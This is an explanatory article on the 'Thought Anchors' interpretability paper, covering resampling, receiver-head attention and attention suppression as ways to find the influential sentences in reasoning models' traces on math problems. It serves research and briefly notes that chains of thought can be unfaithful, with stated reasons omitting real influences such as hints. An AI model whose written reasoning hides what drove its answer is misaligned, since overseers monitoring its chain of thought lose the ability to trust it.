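# Thought Anchors: finding the reasoning steps that matter by resampling a model's chain of thought

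## Why study a reasoning trace sentence by sentence

A thought anchor is a sentence in a language model's written reasoning that has an outsized influence on the later reasoning and the final answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues introduced the term in *Thought Anchors* (2025), along with three methods for finding such sentences. They posted the paper in June 2025 and revised it that October. Paul Bogdan of Duke University and Uzay Macar of Aiphabet are joint first authors. Neel Nanda was the main supervisor, and Arthur Conmy, the other senior author, proposed resampling, the first of the three methods. The work came out of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme in which newer researchers work on AI safety under established mentors.

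The paper is about reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Given a hard mathematics question, such a model may restate the problem, pick a method, calculate, find a discrepancy and start again. Writing a chain of thought generally improves the answer. Earlier work had looked mainly at mathematics and code, but *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) compares three modest-sized reasoning models with and without their chains of thought, and reports better answers with them across a range of subjects.

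Safety researchers read chains of thought, for instance to catch a model planning misbehaviour, but reading does not show which sentences changed the outcome. In a plain-language account of the paper, Bogdan and Macar warn that people who judge importance by reading will often miss the sentence that mattered most. Their methods are meant to find that sentence by experiment.

### How a model produces a trace

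A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each token with a forward pass, a single run through all its layers that turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head gives every token so far a weight and brings in information from each in proportion to that weight, so it can draw mostly on one earlier sentence. The main model in *Thought Anchors* has 48 layers with 40 heads each, for a total of 1,920 heads.

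A forward pass produces a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token at random, favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and starts the next forward pass. Because of these random draws, the same model writes a different chain of thought each time it is given the same question, and it may reach a different answer. A reasoning trace is the chain of thought from one run. The model could have written an enormous number of other traces, and a reader can't tell from one trace alone whether a given sentence was almost inevitable or a fluke. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Branches*, a follow-up by largely the same team, therefore recommend studying the distribution of possible traces instead of any single one.

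Thought Anchors uses resampling to estimate how a model is likely to continue a reasoning trace from a given sentence. Nobody can list the probability of every possible continuation, but a researcher can keep the trace up to that sentence, have the model write the rest again, say a hundred times, and look at where the continuations end up. Each continuation that reaches a final answer is called a rollout. If most rollouts reach the right answer when a certain sentence is present, and most miss it when the model writes something else at that point, the sentence made a difference.

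### Sentences as intermediate states

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's output by tracing the computation inside it. "Thought Anchors" points out that the field's standard methods address single forward passes, whereas reasoning unfolds over many tokens. A trace of 4,000 tokens takes 4,000 forward passes, and the input to each pass includes the output of all the earlier ones. A complete account of one pass would explain one token, such as why the model wrote a particular digit. It would not explain why the model was doing that calculation if the decision to do it came a thousand tokens earlier.

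What researchers do with a single forward pass is break it into intermediate activations, work out how each depends on earlier ones, and alter some to see what changes. Bogdan and colleagues propose doing the same one level up, with sentences as the intermediate states. Nanda's announcement of 26 June 2025, which the blog post *I'm very excited about our vision for "mech interp" of CoT* (2025) reproduces, called reasoning steps "analogous to activations". (The abbreviations stand for mechanistic interpretability and chain of thought.)

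The analogy has some basis in how these models work. Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a later layer back to an earlier one. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps the model can take in sequence without writing anything. A longer computation has to pass through written tokens, which the model reads back in at the first layer. Macar and colleagues draw on this when they say that reasoning models can do far more with a chain of thought, and need one to do it.

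The second reason matters more for resampling. For a fixed model and settings, the text so far determines every activation up to that point, and so the probabilities of everything that could follow. A researcher who cuts a trace at the end of a sentence and restarts the model from there therefore restores its state exactly.

The analogy is loose, though. Activations are continuous numbers, so a researcher can change one slightly, or calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change. Sentences are discrete, so neither is possible with them. Macar and colleagues list this among the difficulties of interpreting reasoning models, along with the randomness of the output, the length of the computation and the lack of an obvious unit of analysis. Also, although the text fixes the model's state, the activations the model computes from a sentence may contain a good deal that the words don't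 convey to a human reader.

Thought Anchors analyzes reasoning traces by sentence rather than by token or paragraph. Tokens are too small to carry a step of reasoning, and there are too many of them. Bogdan and Macar say a trace has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, and the traces in the study are near the top of that range, with about 29 tokens per sentence. The difference is much larger for anyone studying how parts of a trace affect each other, because an average trace in the study has almost nine million pairs of tokens but about 10,300 pairs of sentences. Sentences are also more coherent than tokens. One sentence often states one proposition, and sentence boundaries often match the steps a language model identifies when asked to divide up a piece of reasoning. A paragraph is more likely to combine several steps, which makes it hard to tell which of them affected what came later.

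These arguments are reasonable, but the choice of sentences is an assumption of the method, not a result. Bogdan and Macar call it a starting point and expect that others may find better ways to divide a chain of thought. A step does not always fit in one sentence. In one of the paper's examples of a single kind of step, the model uses two sentences to announce that it made a mistake and propose to reconsider.

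### How far the approach relies on text alone

Only one of the three methods in *Thought Anchors* works from text alone, so the paper is not a proposal to replace the study of activations with the study of text. That method, resampling, is a black-box method, meaning that it needs no access to the model's internals. It does need a model that can continue from a partial chain of thought, many rollouts, and a way to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, for which the paper uses a small separate language model. It can't be used with a commercial service that hides its chain of thought or doesn't let users restart a model in the middle of one. It also takes a lot of computation, since a trace of average length needs more than 14,000 rollouts at 100 per sentence.

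The other two methods are white-box, meaning they need access to the model's internals. One uses the attention weights to find heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The other blocks all later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence and measures what changes. Like resampling, both methods give results for whole sentences. The attention analysis, for instance, averages the weights between pairs of tokens into a single figure for each pair of sentences. So Thought Anchors proposes that researchers state their explanations at the level of sentences, whatever evidence they use.

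### Influence and faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it correctly describes the computation that produced the answer. Bogdan and colleagues accept, based on earlier experiments by other groups, that chains of thought cannot be relied on to be faithful. Their method analyzes the text but does not require it to be faithful, because it measures influence. A sentence is influential if the later text would have come out differently without it. This can be true whether or not the sentence gives a true account of why the model wrote it, because once written, it is part of the input to every later forward pass.

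A sentence in a reasoning trace can determine the model's answer while leaving out part of the reason for it. Suppose a hint that the answer is B makes the model more likely to write that a certain method looks reliable, and that method leads to B. In runs where the model writes something else at that point, it uses another method and gets C. Resampling would correctly mark the sentence about reliability as decisive, but that sentence gives reliability as the reason for choosing the method, when the hint also influenced the choice. A sentence can also be an accurate report and make no difference, because the model would have reached the same answer without it.

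A researcher can therefore learn something from resampling even an unfaithful trace. If the model's answer were in effect fixed before it wrote anything, the answers would stay the same whichever sentence the researcher replaced. Resampling alone cannot show what inside the model determined the answer.

Researchers who study faithfulness usually ask why a model fails to mention something that influenced it. Bogdan and Macar suggest first asking why the model writes any given sentence, and they expect the answer to help explain the omissions. *Thought Branches* examines one version of this question, whether a reason that a model states for an action is a cause of that action.

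### The models, the problems and the labels

Most of the experiments use DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by training a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on text from DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model, R1. Researchers like these distilled models because they are a manageable size and their reasoning can be inspected. *From Reasoning to Answer* gives the same two reasons for using three others from the series. Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling and attention-reading analyses, but not the attention-blocking one, on a second distilled model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

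The questions come from MATH, a standard collection of competition-style mathematics problems. One is how many binary digits it takes to write the base-16 number 66666, and another is how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and chose ten challenging ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They used that range because if a model always gets a problem right, no sentence can change the outcome. The findings therefore describe problems at the edge of the model's ability, where one step in the reasoning can plausibly decide the result.

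Thought Anchors uses 20 traces, one that ended in the correct answer and one that did not for each of ten mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The analysis excludes sentences after a trace had converged, defined as the point from which more than 98% of resampled continuations gave the same answer. The traces supply a few thousand sentences, a fair number for comparing kinds of sentence, but they all come from the same ten problems.

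To make that comparison, "Thought Anchors" sorts sentences into eight categories by function, adapting a scheme from earlier work by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues. The examples below are adapted from the paper's, which all concern the area of a circle.

| Category | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates the problem | I need the area of a circle of radius 5 cm. |
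| Plan generation | Decides what to do next | I'll use the area formula. |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, formula or detail | A circle's area is πr². |
| Active computation | Calculates or manipulates | With r = 5, that gives 25π. |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, re-evaluates or backtracks | Wait, I made a mistake earlier. |
| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarises results | So the area is 25π square cm. |
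| Self checking | Verifies an earlier step | Let me verify: π × 5² = 25π. |
| Final answer emission | States the answer | Therefore, the answer is 25π. |

Active computation is the largest category, with 32.7% of sentences, ahead of fact retrieval (20.1%), plan generation (15.5%) and uncertainty management (14.0%). Problem setup and final answers are rare, at 2.4% and 0.7%.

OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the labels. It received the problem and the whole trace, split into sentences, and returned one or more labels for each sentence, along with a list of the earlier sentences that sentence depends on. The paper's best-known finding, that planning and uncertainty sentences matter more than calculations, relies on these labels. The categories sometimes overlap. GPT-4o's instructions counted proposing an alternative plan as uncertainty management, so a sentence that drops one method and suggests another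 could reasonably go there or under plan generation. This overlap has little effect on the main finding, which ranks both categories above calculations.

There is also some evidence that the labels track a real difference inside the model. Thought Anchors describes a simple classifier trained to predict a sentence's category from the model's last-layer activations. On sentences from traces it had not seen in training, the classifier scored 0.71 out of 1 on a measure that averages performance over the eight categories. It correctly identified 79% of uncertainty-management sentences and 74% of active-computation sentences. Its errors tended to fall between related categories; for example, it labelled 15% of final answers as result consolidation. The classifier may be relying on little more than wording, since a sentence that begins with "Wait" is easy to recognise, but its accuracy makes it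 unlikely that GPT-4o assigned the labels arbitrarily.

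## Measuring a sentence's importance by resampling

Before Thought Anchors, researchers often estimated the importance of a reasoning step by interrupting the model and making it answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues ran this test too, for comparison. After each sentence of a trace, they cut the model off, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and collected 100 answers. They defined a sentence's forced-answer importance as the KL divergence between the distributions of answers given just before and just after it. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are the same.

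This test can underrate a sentence that starts a computation the model finishes much later. Suppose the model writes that it will convert a number to decimal, and the conversion gives it the right answer twenty sentences later. If a researcher interrupts the model right after it states this plan, it hasn't done the conversion yet, so its answers hardly change and the plan scores close to zero. The calculation that finally produces the number scores high instead, even if the model was almost certain to carry it out after stating the plan.

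### The procedure

Resampling avoids this problem by letting the model finish. To score a sentence S, the researchers:

1. keep the trace up to and including S, have the model write the rest 100 times, and record the final answers, A;
2. cut the trace just before S and again have the model write the rest 100 times, so that each rollout begins with a replacement sentence, T, and ends in an answer, A′;
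3. discard the rollouts from step 2 in which T means much the same as S;
4. calculate how far the remaining answers differ from those in step 1.

The result is the counterfactual importance of S:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T differs from S) || p(A) ]

Here D_KL[P || Q] is the KL divergence, the sum over all answers a of P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)). Its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Leaving out step 3 gives a simpler score, which Bogdan and colleagues call resampling importance.

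The replacements are on-policy, meaning the model would plausibly have written them at that point, and nobody has to invent and insert an alternative. Which sentences are plausible depends on the sampling settings. Thought Anchors uses a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens more strongly than the model's own probabilities do, and a second setting that rules out the least likely tokens.

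For step 3, a small language model turns each sentence into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, which is meant to capture its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The researchers treat T as different from S if the similarity is below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements. About half of all replacements therefore count as different, but these may not be the ones that change the meaning.

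### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. They describe a sentence S in a trace where the model's final answer is either 19 or 20.

| Rollouts | Answer 19 | Answer 20 | Share answering 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With S (100) | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Replacement differs in meaning (60) | 12 | 48 | 20% |
| Replacement is similar (40) | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| All replacements (100) | 44 | 56 | 44% |

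Counterfactual importance compares the second row with the first:

0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 0.83 nats

Resampling importance compares the last row with the first:

0.44 × ln(0.44 / 0.8) + 0.56 × ln(0.56 / 0.2) = 0.31 nats

The unfiltered score is lower because in 40 of the 100 replacement rollouts the model wrote nearly the same sentence again and reached the same answers. If similar replacements lead to the same answers as S, including them can only lower the score. This contradicts an appendix to Thought Anchors, which suggests that the unfiltered score may overestimate the importance of sentences that the model tends to repeat.

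The score has no sign, so a sentence that makes a correct answer more likely can score as high as one that makes it less likely. Accuracy, the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, distinguishes the two. The researchers plot accuracy at each sentence because it is more intuitive than KL divergence. But the score captures changes that accuracy misses, such as a switch from one wrong answer to another.

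### Which kinds of sentence score highest

Bogdan and colleagues found that plan generation and uncertainty management, two of their eight sentence categories, had higher counterfactual importance than fact retrieval or active computation. On the forced-answer test, active computation ranked highest. The same pattern appeared when they repeated the resampling on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using the same ten problems and 20 new traces.

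The two rankings are compatible because one test measures how a sentence changes the answer the model could give at that point, while the other measures how it changes the answer the model eventually reaches. A calculation often changes the first but less often the second, since an earlier sentence may have made the calculation almost inevitable. The second measure is usually more useful for explaining why a trace reached its answer.

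Where sentences fall in a trace may explain part of the ranking. Final-answer sentences scored lowest, and they come on average about nine-tenths of the way through, when there is little left to influence. Problem-setup sentences come about a tenth of the way through and scored moderately high. Self-checking sentences, which tend to fall in the second half, scored lower.

When the researchers resampled an uncertainty or planning sentence, the model often wrote something with a different meaning, but it tended to reproduce calculations. It usually replaced one expression of doubt with another, whereas it replaced plans with sentences from various categories. So a plan's score often compares having that plan with having no plan at that point, rather than with having another plan.

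### Sentence 13 of the base-16 problem

In the paper's main example, the model has to work out how many binary digits, or bits, it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. In the trace that reached the correct answer, the model begins with a shortcut, multiplying five base-16 digits by four bits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in four bits and the initial zero doesn't count.

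Accuracy in the resampled rollouts falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 as the model settles on 20 bits. At sentence 13 the model proposes converting the number to decimal and working out the bits from that, and accuracy jumps. The model then calculates that 66666 in base 16 is 419,430, which lies between 2^18 (262,144) and 2^19 (524,288) and so needs 19 bits. It identifies the conflict with its earlier answer, repeats the arithmetic, and eventually suggests that leading zeros are not counted.

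Sentence 13 had by far the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Bogdan and Macar report that the alternatives at that position typically led to wrong answers. The forced-answer test misses the sentence's importance, as one would expect, since the only answer the model had worked out by then was 20.

A reader could easily have picked a sentence other than 13. Sentence 12 mentions that a leading zero might affect the count, which is where the shortcut goes wrong, but accuracy was still falling at that point. Sentence 41 first states the answer, 19, and sentence 66 explains the error, but by then the model was already following the approach it chose at sentence 13.

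The paper lists five replacements the model wrote for sentence 13. Three led to wrong answers. In one the model started writing the first digit as 0110, in another it proposed converting the first few digits to binary, and in the third it said only that it would think about the conversion process. Of the two that led to the correct answer, one proposed converting the number to decimal first and the other proposed converting it "step by step". The first restates the plan in sentence 13, so it is the kind of replacement the similarity filter is meant to remove. The paper gives the result of a single rollout for each of the five, so they illustrate the finding, but the evidence for it is the full set of rollouts.

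### Effects on later sentences

The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects another. The researchers take a later sentence from the original trace and check whether each rollout contains a match, defined as a sentence with a similarity of at least 0.8. The importance of S for that later sentence is the share of rollouts containing a match when S is present, minus the share when a different sentence replaces S. The result is positive if S makes the later sentence more likely and negative if S makes it less likely.

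In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. One sentence of its reasoning, a plan to count the 4s in the units place, raises the probability of a later one, "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39. The connection is obvious, so detecting it is a useful check on the measure.

Later in the trace, the model counts 187 fours and 98 eights and gets a difference of 89. The correct difference is 90, because the model missed a 4 in the units place. The sentence stating 89 makes the model more likely to remark next that the difference seems large (by 0.24 in probability), and that remark makes it more likely to go through each step again (by 0.32). We can therefore trace how the model came to check its work, although the check did not correct the answer.

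These figures include both the direct and indirect effects of one sentence on another. If S leads the model to write a second sentence, and the second leads it to write a third, S counts as affecting the third even if the model doesn't directly use S when writing it.

### How reliable the scores are

If the model reaches an answer half the time, the typical sampling error with 100 rollouts is 5 percentage points. The similarity filter can make this error much larger. If only ten replacements differ in meaning from the original sentence, the error is about 16 points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores based on fewer than about ten such replacements are unreliable.

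Small samples also tend to inflate KL divergence, because chance differences between two sets of answers count as divergence. This should affect calculations more than plans or expressions of doubt, since the model more often writes the same calculation again when resampled, leaving fewer different replacements to measure. The bias would therefore raise the scores of calculations more, so it can't explain why they came out lower.

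*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) measures the noise more directly. Silico, an AI agent that carried out the research under human direction, resampled R1-Distill-Llama-8B at every sentence on 100 multiple-choice questions, with up to 200 samples at each point, and compared separate batches of samples. The differences between batches shrank roughly with the square root of the number of samples, as expected from pure sampling noise, so halving the noise takes four times as many rollouts. With many samples, the distribution of answers was stable or drifted slowly over long stretches, with occasional sharp jumps. This suggests that a large jump like the one at sentence 13 is probably real, but the order of sentences with middling scores may depend a good deal on chance. However, the rollouts in that study were at most 1,536 tokens long, while the traces in Thought Anchors average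 more than 4,000.

The category results come from only ten problems, all at the edge of the model's ability, and more rollouts would not make up for having so few problems.

A necessary step can still get a low score. In the base-16 trace, the model calculates that 6 × 65,536 is 393,216, a figure it needs to convert the number to decimal. If it wrote something else at that point, such as the next multiplication, it would most likely come back and do the first one later. The final answers would then stay the same, and the sentence would score near zero. Macar and colleagues address this with a measure called resilience, which counts how many times an idea must be resampled away before it stops reappearing.

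### What resampling costs

The rollouts that start just after one sentence also start just before the next, so the researchers can use each set twice. That keeps the total for an average trace to about 14,400 rollouts. Their lengths range from about 4,200 tokens at the beginning of the trace to very few near the end. If they average about half the full length, the total is roughly 30 million tokens, or about 7,000 times the length of the trace. At that rate, the 20 traces from the main model would take about 600 million tokens.

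*Forking Fast* describes a way to reduce the number of samples needed. Its statistical model detects sharp jumps in the distribution of answers, then pools the answers from neighbouring sentences between those jumps. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, pooling made 30 samples per sentence about as accurate as 93 without it, but at 100 samples it gave almost no improvement. Pooling was slightly less accurate than the raw data at the largest jumps, which matter most to someone looking for thought anchors. The method also estimates the overall distribution of answers at each point without supplying more replacement sentences that differ in meaning, so it would help less with counterfactual importance than with the unfiltered score.

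### Resampling at tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model not trained as a reasoning model, through a commercial service that could continue an unfinished response. Starting with one response to a question, they replaced each token in turn with every alternative that had a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations for each alternative. They weighted the resulting answers by the probability of each alternative and used a statistical test to find where the answers changed suddenly. Unlike resampling by sentence, their method needs the probabilities of individual tokens.

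Bigelow and colleagues found that a single token could change the outcome. One question required GPT-3.5 to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the model wrote "Mia Sara", after which almost every continuation gave that answer. Other changes happened at less obvious places, such as an opening parenthesis in a maths problem. They found at least one sudden change in 63% of responses when the model had to join the last letters of four names, in 27% to 43% on the mathematics and question-answering tasks, and in none on a simple puzzle about coin flips.

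The analysis used about a million tokens per response, which cost about $2. That is far less than 30 million tokens, mainly because GPT-3.5's responses were much shorter than a reasoning trace. The researchers still named cost as a limitation and studied only 30 questions per task.

In a published reply, the Thought Anchors team accepts that the two methods are similar but says its own differs in using sentences and focusing on reasoning models. The team reports that, on difficult questions, a version of Llama 70B trained for reasoning writes about ten times as many sentences as the ordinary version does when told to think step by step. It also suggests that reasoning models are more likely to go back and correct mistakes, so fewer mistakes would affect the final answer. The team suggests that these models may also organise their reasoning around plans more, but has no evidence for this yet.

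Working with sentences lets researchers sort them by function and compare the categories, which would make little sense for a token such as a parenthesis. But if a sentence scores highly because of one word, resampling whole sentences will not show which word. *Forking Fast* found sharp jumps both in an ordinary chat model, resampled by token, and in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model resampled by sentence. A reasoning model's ability to correct itself evidently does not remove these jumps, at least on fairly short multiple-choice problems.

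## Following influence through the model's attention

Resampling can show that a sentence changes the outcome, but not how later parts of the trace use it. The model carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones only through its attention heads, so if a few sentences steer a trace, later tokens may attend to them more than to other sentences. Bogdan and colleagues looked for this pattern in the attention weights. They then blocked attention to one sentence at a time to see which later sentences depended on it.

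### Finding the receiver heads

A receiver head is an attention head that concentrates on a few earlier sentences, and a broadcasting sentence is one that attracts this attention. To find receiver heads, the researchers took four steps for every head in the model:

1. average the attention weights between the tokens of each pair of sentences, which gives a table with one figure per pair;
2. for each sentence, average the attention it receives from sentences at least four places later;
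3. calculate the kurtosis of those averages, a measure of how far a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers;
4. average the kurtosis over the 20 traces and rank the heads by it.

Step 2 leaves out close neighbours because the aim is to find long-distance connections. For step 3, kurtosis takes each value's distance from the mean in standard deviations, raises it to the fourth power, and averages the results. The fourth power makes outliers count for far more than ordinary values. Suppose a trace has ten sentences, and a head divides its attention equally among some of them and gives the others none:

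| Sentences that share the attention | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 of 10 | 3.25 |
| 1 of 10 | 8.1 |

Kurtosis depends on how a head distributes its attention among distant sentences, regardless of how much they receive in total. A head that gives nearly all its attention to the last few words can still rank high if most of the rest goes to one distant sentence. A high rank therefore doesn't show that the head moves much information from the distant sentences it attends to most.

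The researchers scored each sentence by the average attention it receives through the highest-ranked heads. In the main model, plan generation, uncertainty management and self-checking sentences scored highest, and active computation scored very low. The differences looked smaller in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but all three categories still scored significantly higher than both fact retrieval and active computation.

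The number of heads in the score varies between analyses. Bogdan and colleagues used the top 16 to compare categories in the main model, the top 32 for the base-16 trace, and the top 64 to compare attention with resampling. They also used 64 for the Llama model because that made the differences between categories more pronounced. Choosing the number this way can make an effect look larger than it is, although they report that the same categories scored highest either way.

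### How consistent the heads are

Some heads seem to play this role consistently. When the researchers split the problems in half, a head's kurtosis in one half correlated with its kurtosis in the other at r = .67. Receiver heads were more common in the later layers of the main model, but the Llama model showed no such trend.

The top 16 heads also tended to favour the same sentences. The average correlation between pairs of these heads was .60, compared with .45 for randomly selected heads, so most of the agreement is common to attention heads in general. Some of it may come from where sentences fall in the trace.

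To see whether training for reasoning produces this focus, the team ran the base version of Qwen-14B over the same traces. The highest-scoring sentences received up to 1.8 times as much attention through the top 16 heads in the reasoning model as in the base model, and low-scoring sentences received less. But the difference did not appear with Llama-8B, and the paper calls the conclusion "somewhat tenuous". The comparison also calls for caution because the reasoning model wrote the traces, and the base model might not have produced the same text.

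### Removing receiver heads

If receiver heads matter for reasoning, removing them should hurt accuracy more than removing other heads. Bogdan and colleagues tested this by ablation (disabling a component and measuring the effect). They chose 32 MATH problems that the intact model solved between 10% and 90% of the time, and ran the model 16 times on each.

Thought Anchors compares removing the heads with the highest kurtosis with a control that removes the same number from each layer, chosen at random from the remaining heads. Matching by layer rules out the possibility that receiver heads look important only because many of them are in late layers.

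| Heads removed (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads had no significant effect in either condition. With 256 heads removed, the gap between the conditions was about 4 points, well within the margin of error. With 512 removed, it was nearly 10 points and statistically significant (p = .02). The gap stayed about the same when the researchers excluded responses that had not reached an answer within 16,384 tokens, instead of counting them as wrong.

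In some late layers, more than half the heads were among the 512, so there weren't enough others to serve as controls. For those layers, the researchers instead used the heads with the lowest kurtosis as controls, so the two conditions removed some of the same heads. This overlap would tend to shrink the gap between the conditions, so it doesn't explain the result.

The larger problem is that 512 heads are more than a quarter of the model's total, whereas the sentence scores use between 16 and 64. The experiment supports the claim that high-kurtosis heads matter more as a group, but it provides little evidence about the few heads that the team uses to identify broadcasting sentences. The paper suggests that the model can cope with losing a few heads because a long trace gives it many chances to correct errors. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

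Accuracy also can't show why the heads matter, since they might do something useful other than pass on information from thought anchors. A more direct test would be to remove the heads and see whether planning sentences lose their influence. A blog post, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, tried this on one problem and found that the counterfactual importance of planning sentences instead roughly doubled, while that of calculations fell. Removing random heads also made planning sentences more important, and removing receiver heads from another model, Qwen3-14B, had no significant effect. With only 12 rollouts, the result is too noisy to be strong evidence against the original interpretation, but it doesn't support it either.

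### Blocking attention to one sentence

Attention weights show where a head draws information from, not whether the information changed anything. The third method, attention suppression, intervenes on the model to find out:

1. Run the model over the finished trace and record its probabilities for the next token at every position.
2. Run it over the same text again, blocking all later tokens from attending to one chosen sentence in every layer and head.
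3. At each later token, calculate the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Take the logarithm of each divergence and average the logarithms over each later sentence.

Each later sentence gets a number for how strongly it depends on the blocked one. Repeating the procedure for every sentence gives a table of effects for the whole trace. This takes much less compute than resampling because the model doesn't write anything new. A trace of average length needs about 145 passes over its text, or roughly 600,000 tokens, compared with about 30 million for resampling.

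The logarithm in step 4 prevents a single token from dominating the average. Suppose the divergences at three tokens are 0.001, 0.001 and 1. Their ordinary average is 0.33, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.01. But a real dependency may involve just one token, such as a digit the model copies from an earlier result, and this average will understate it.

A plan can have a large effect under resampling and a small one under suppression, because suppression leaves the text fixed. Sentence 13 of the base-16 trace is the plan to convert the number to decimal. When the researchers resample it, the conversion that followed disappears as well. The conversion remains when they only block attention to sentence 13, and sentence 15 still begins "So, to convert", which is enough for the model to predict much of what follows without access to the original plan.

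Bogdan and colleagues suppress attention to a sentence to isolate its direct effect on another, whereas resampling also captures indirect effects. However, suppression still measures some indirect influence, because the sentences in between can't attend to the blocked sentence either. The activations for those sentences therefore change, and later tokens draw on them.

### Links within the base-16 trace

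Resampling identified sentence 13 as the point where the base-16 trace turned towards the correct answer of 19 bits. The two white-box methods give more detail about how the model reasoned from there.

Receiver heads attend strongly to sentences 20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64, which mostly mark the start of a new stage. The model starts calculating the terms of the decimal number at sentence 20 and introduces a formula for the number of bits at 34. It recalls its earlier answer of 20 bits at 42, starts checking its arithmetic at 46, accepts the result at 59, and returns to the conflict between the two answers at 64.

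Attention suppression adds connections between stages. Bogdan and colleagues highlight three links that together form a pattern of self-correction:

- **12 to 43:** The model decides to check its answer of 20 bits, and later notes that the decimal method gives 19.
- **43 to 65:** Having noted the answer of 19, it asks why the two answers differ.
- **12 to 66:** Sentence 12 mentions that a leading zero might affect the count, and sentence 66 explains the difference by saying that leading zeros don't count.

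Two more links connect the calculation of 419,430 at sentence 32 with the decision to check it at sentence 46 and the confirmation at sentence 59. The paper tentatively describes the self-correction pattern as a circuit, the usual interpretability term for a set of connected components, in this case sentences, that together carry out a function.

Resampling missed a possible role for sentence 12, the remark about a leading zero. Accuracy was still falling at that point, and sentence 13 led to the right answer, so sentence 12 seemed to have no useful effect on the answer. But suppression links it to sentence 66, which suggests that the model used the remark 54 sentences later to explain why its first answer was wrong.

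Repeated wording could also explain this link. Both sentences contain the phrase "leading zero", and blocking the first occurrence of a phrase can make the second harder to predict even if no reasoning connects them. *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, which applied the same method to legal reasoning, warns that many of its long-distance links may be artefacts of this kind. Repeated wording is less likely to explain the link from 43 to 65 because those two sentences have few words in common.

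The team also built its account from only five of the 2,701 possible pairs of sentences in the 74-sentence published transcript. Each of the five is a local peak in the table of effects, but the team doesn't report how many other peaks don't fit the account. The account is a reasonable hypothesis about one trace. Researchers could test it by replacing sentence 12 with one that doesn't mention leading zeros, keeping the rest of the text up to sentence 65, and checking whether the model still finds the explanation.

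The October 2025 revision of the paper uses links between sentences more broadly. According to its abstract, they can help predict how difficult a problem is, and how far questions in different domains involve sequential or diffuse reasoning. Sequential reasoning presumably means that each step depends mainly on the one before it, and diffuse reasoning that a step depends on many earlier ones. These uses can tolerate more errors in individual links than the base-16 account can, because the errors may average out over many traces. Models tend to write more when a problem is hard, so links would need to predict difficulty better than the length of the trace does to be useful for that purpose.

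### How far the three methods agree

The original abstract presents the three methods' consistency as a reason to trust sentence-level analysis. Bogdan and colleagues measured this consistency with rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put everything in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Measures compared | Mean rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
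| Receiver-head attention and resampling | .22 | .17 to .30 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | .19 | .10 to .28 |
| Suppression and resampling, all sentence pairs | .20 | .12 to .27 |
| Suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | .34 | .27 to .40 |

The agreement is consistent but weak. Receiver-head attention correlated positively with resampling in 18 of the 20 traces, and suppression in 19. But at a correlation of about .2, a sentence in the top half on one measure would be in the top half on the other only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

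The team calls the correlations between suppression and resampling substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different kinds of influence and the resampling scores are noisy. It also expected and found that the methods agree more closely for sentences near each other, where direct effects should make up more of the total. Both points are partly convincing, but noise alone is unlikely to explain such low correlations. Even if noise accounted for half the variation in the resampling scores, correcting for it would raise a correlation of .20 only to about .28.

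Some of the agreement might also come from the distance between sentences. In legal reasoning, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* found that links between adjacent sentences dominated the suppression results. If effects in both methods weaken with distance, their tables will correlate even when the methods pick out different sentences as important.

The two measures disagree most clearly on self-checking sentences, which attract a lot of attention through receiver heads but have low counterfactual importance. This makes sense if the model often refers back to a check that only confirmed what it already had, because such a check would affect the later text without changing the answer. So a broadcasting sentence is not necessarily a thought anchor, in the sense of a sentence that decides the outcome. The correlation of .22 doesn't settle the matter, because it compares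 attention with a sentence's effect on later sentences, not on the final answer.

The base-16 trace shows the same gap. Sentence 13 stands out in the team's diagram because of its resampling score, but it isn't part of any of the five suppression links. Together the methods give a coherent account of the trace, largely by contributing different pieces of it.

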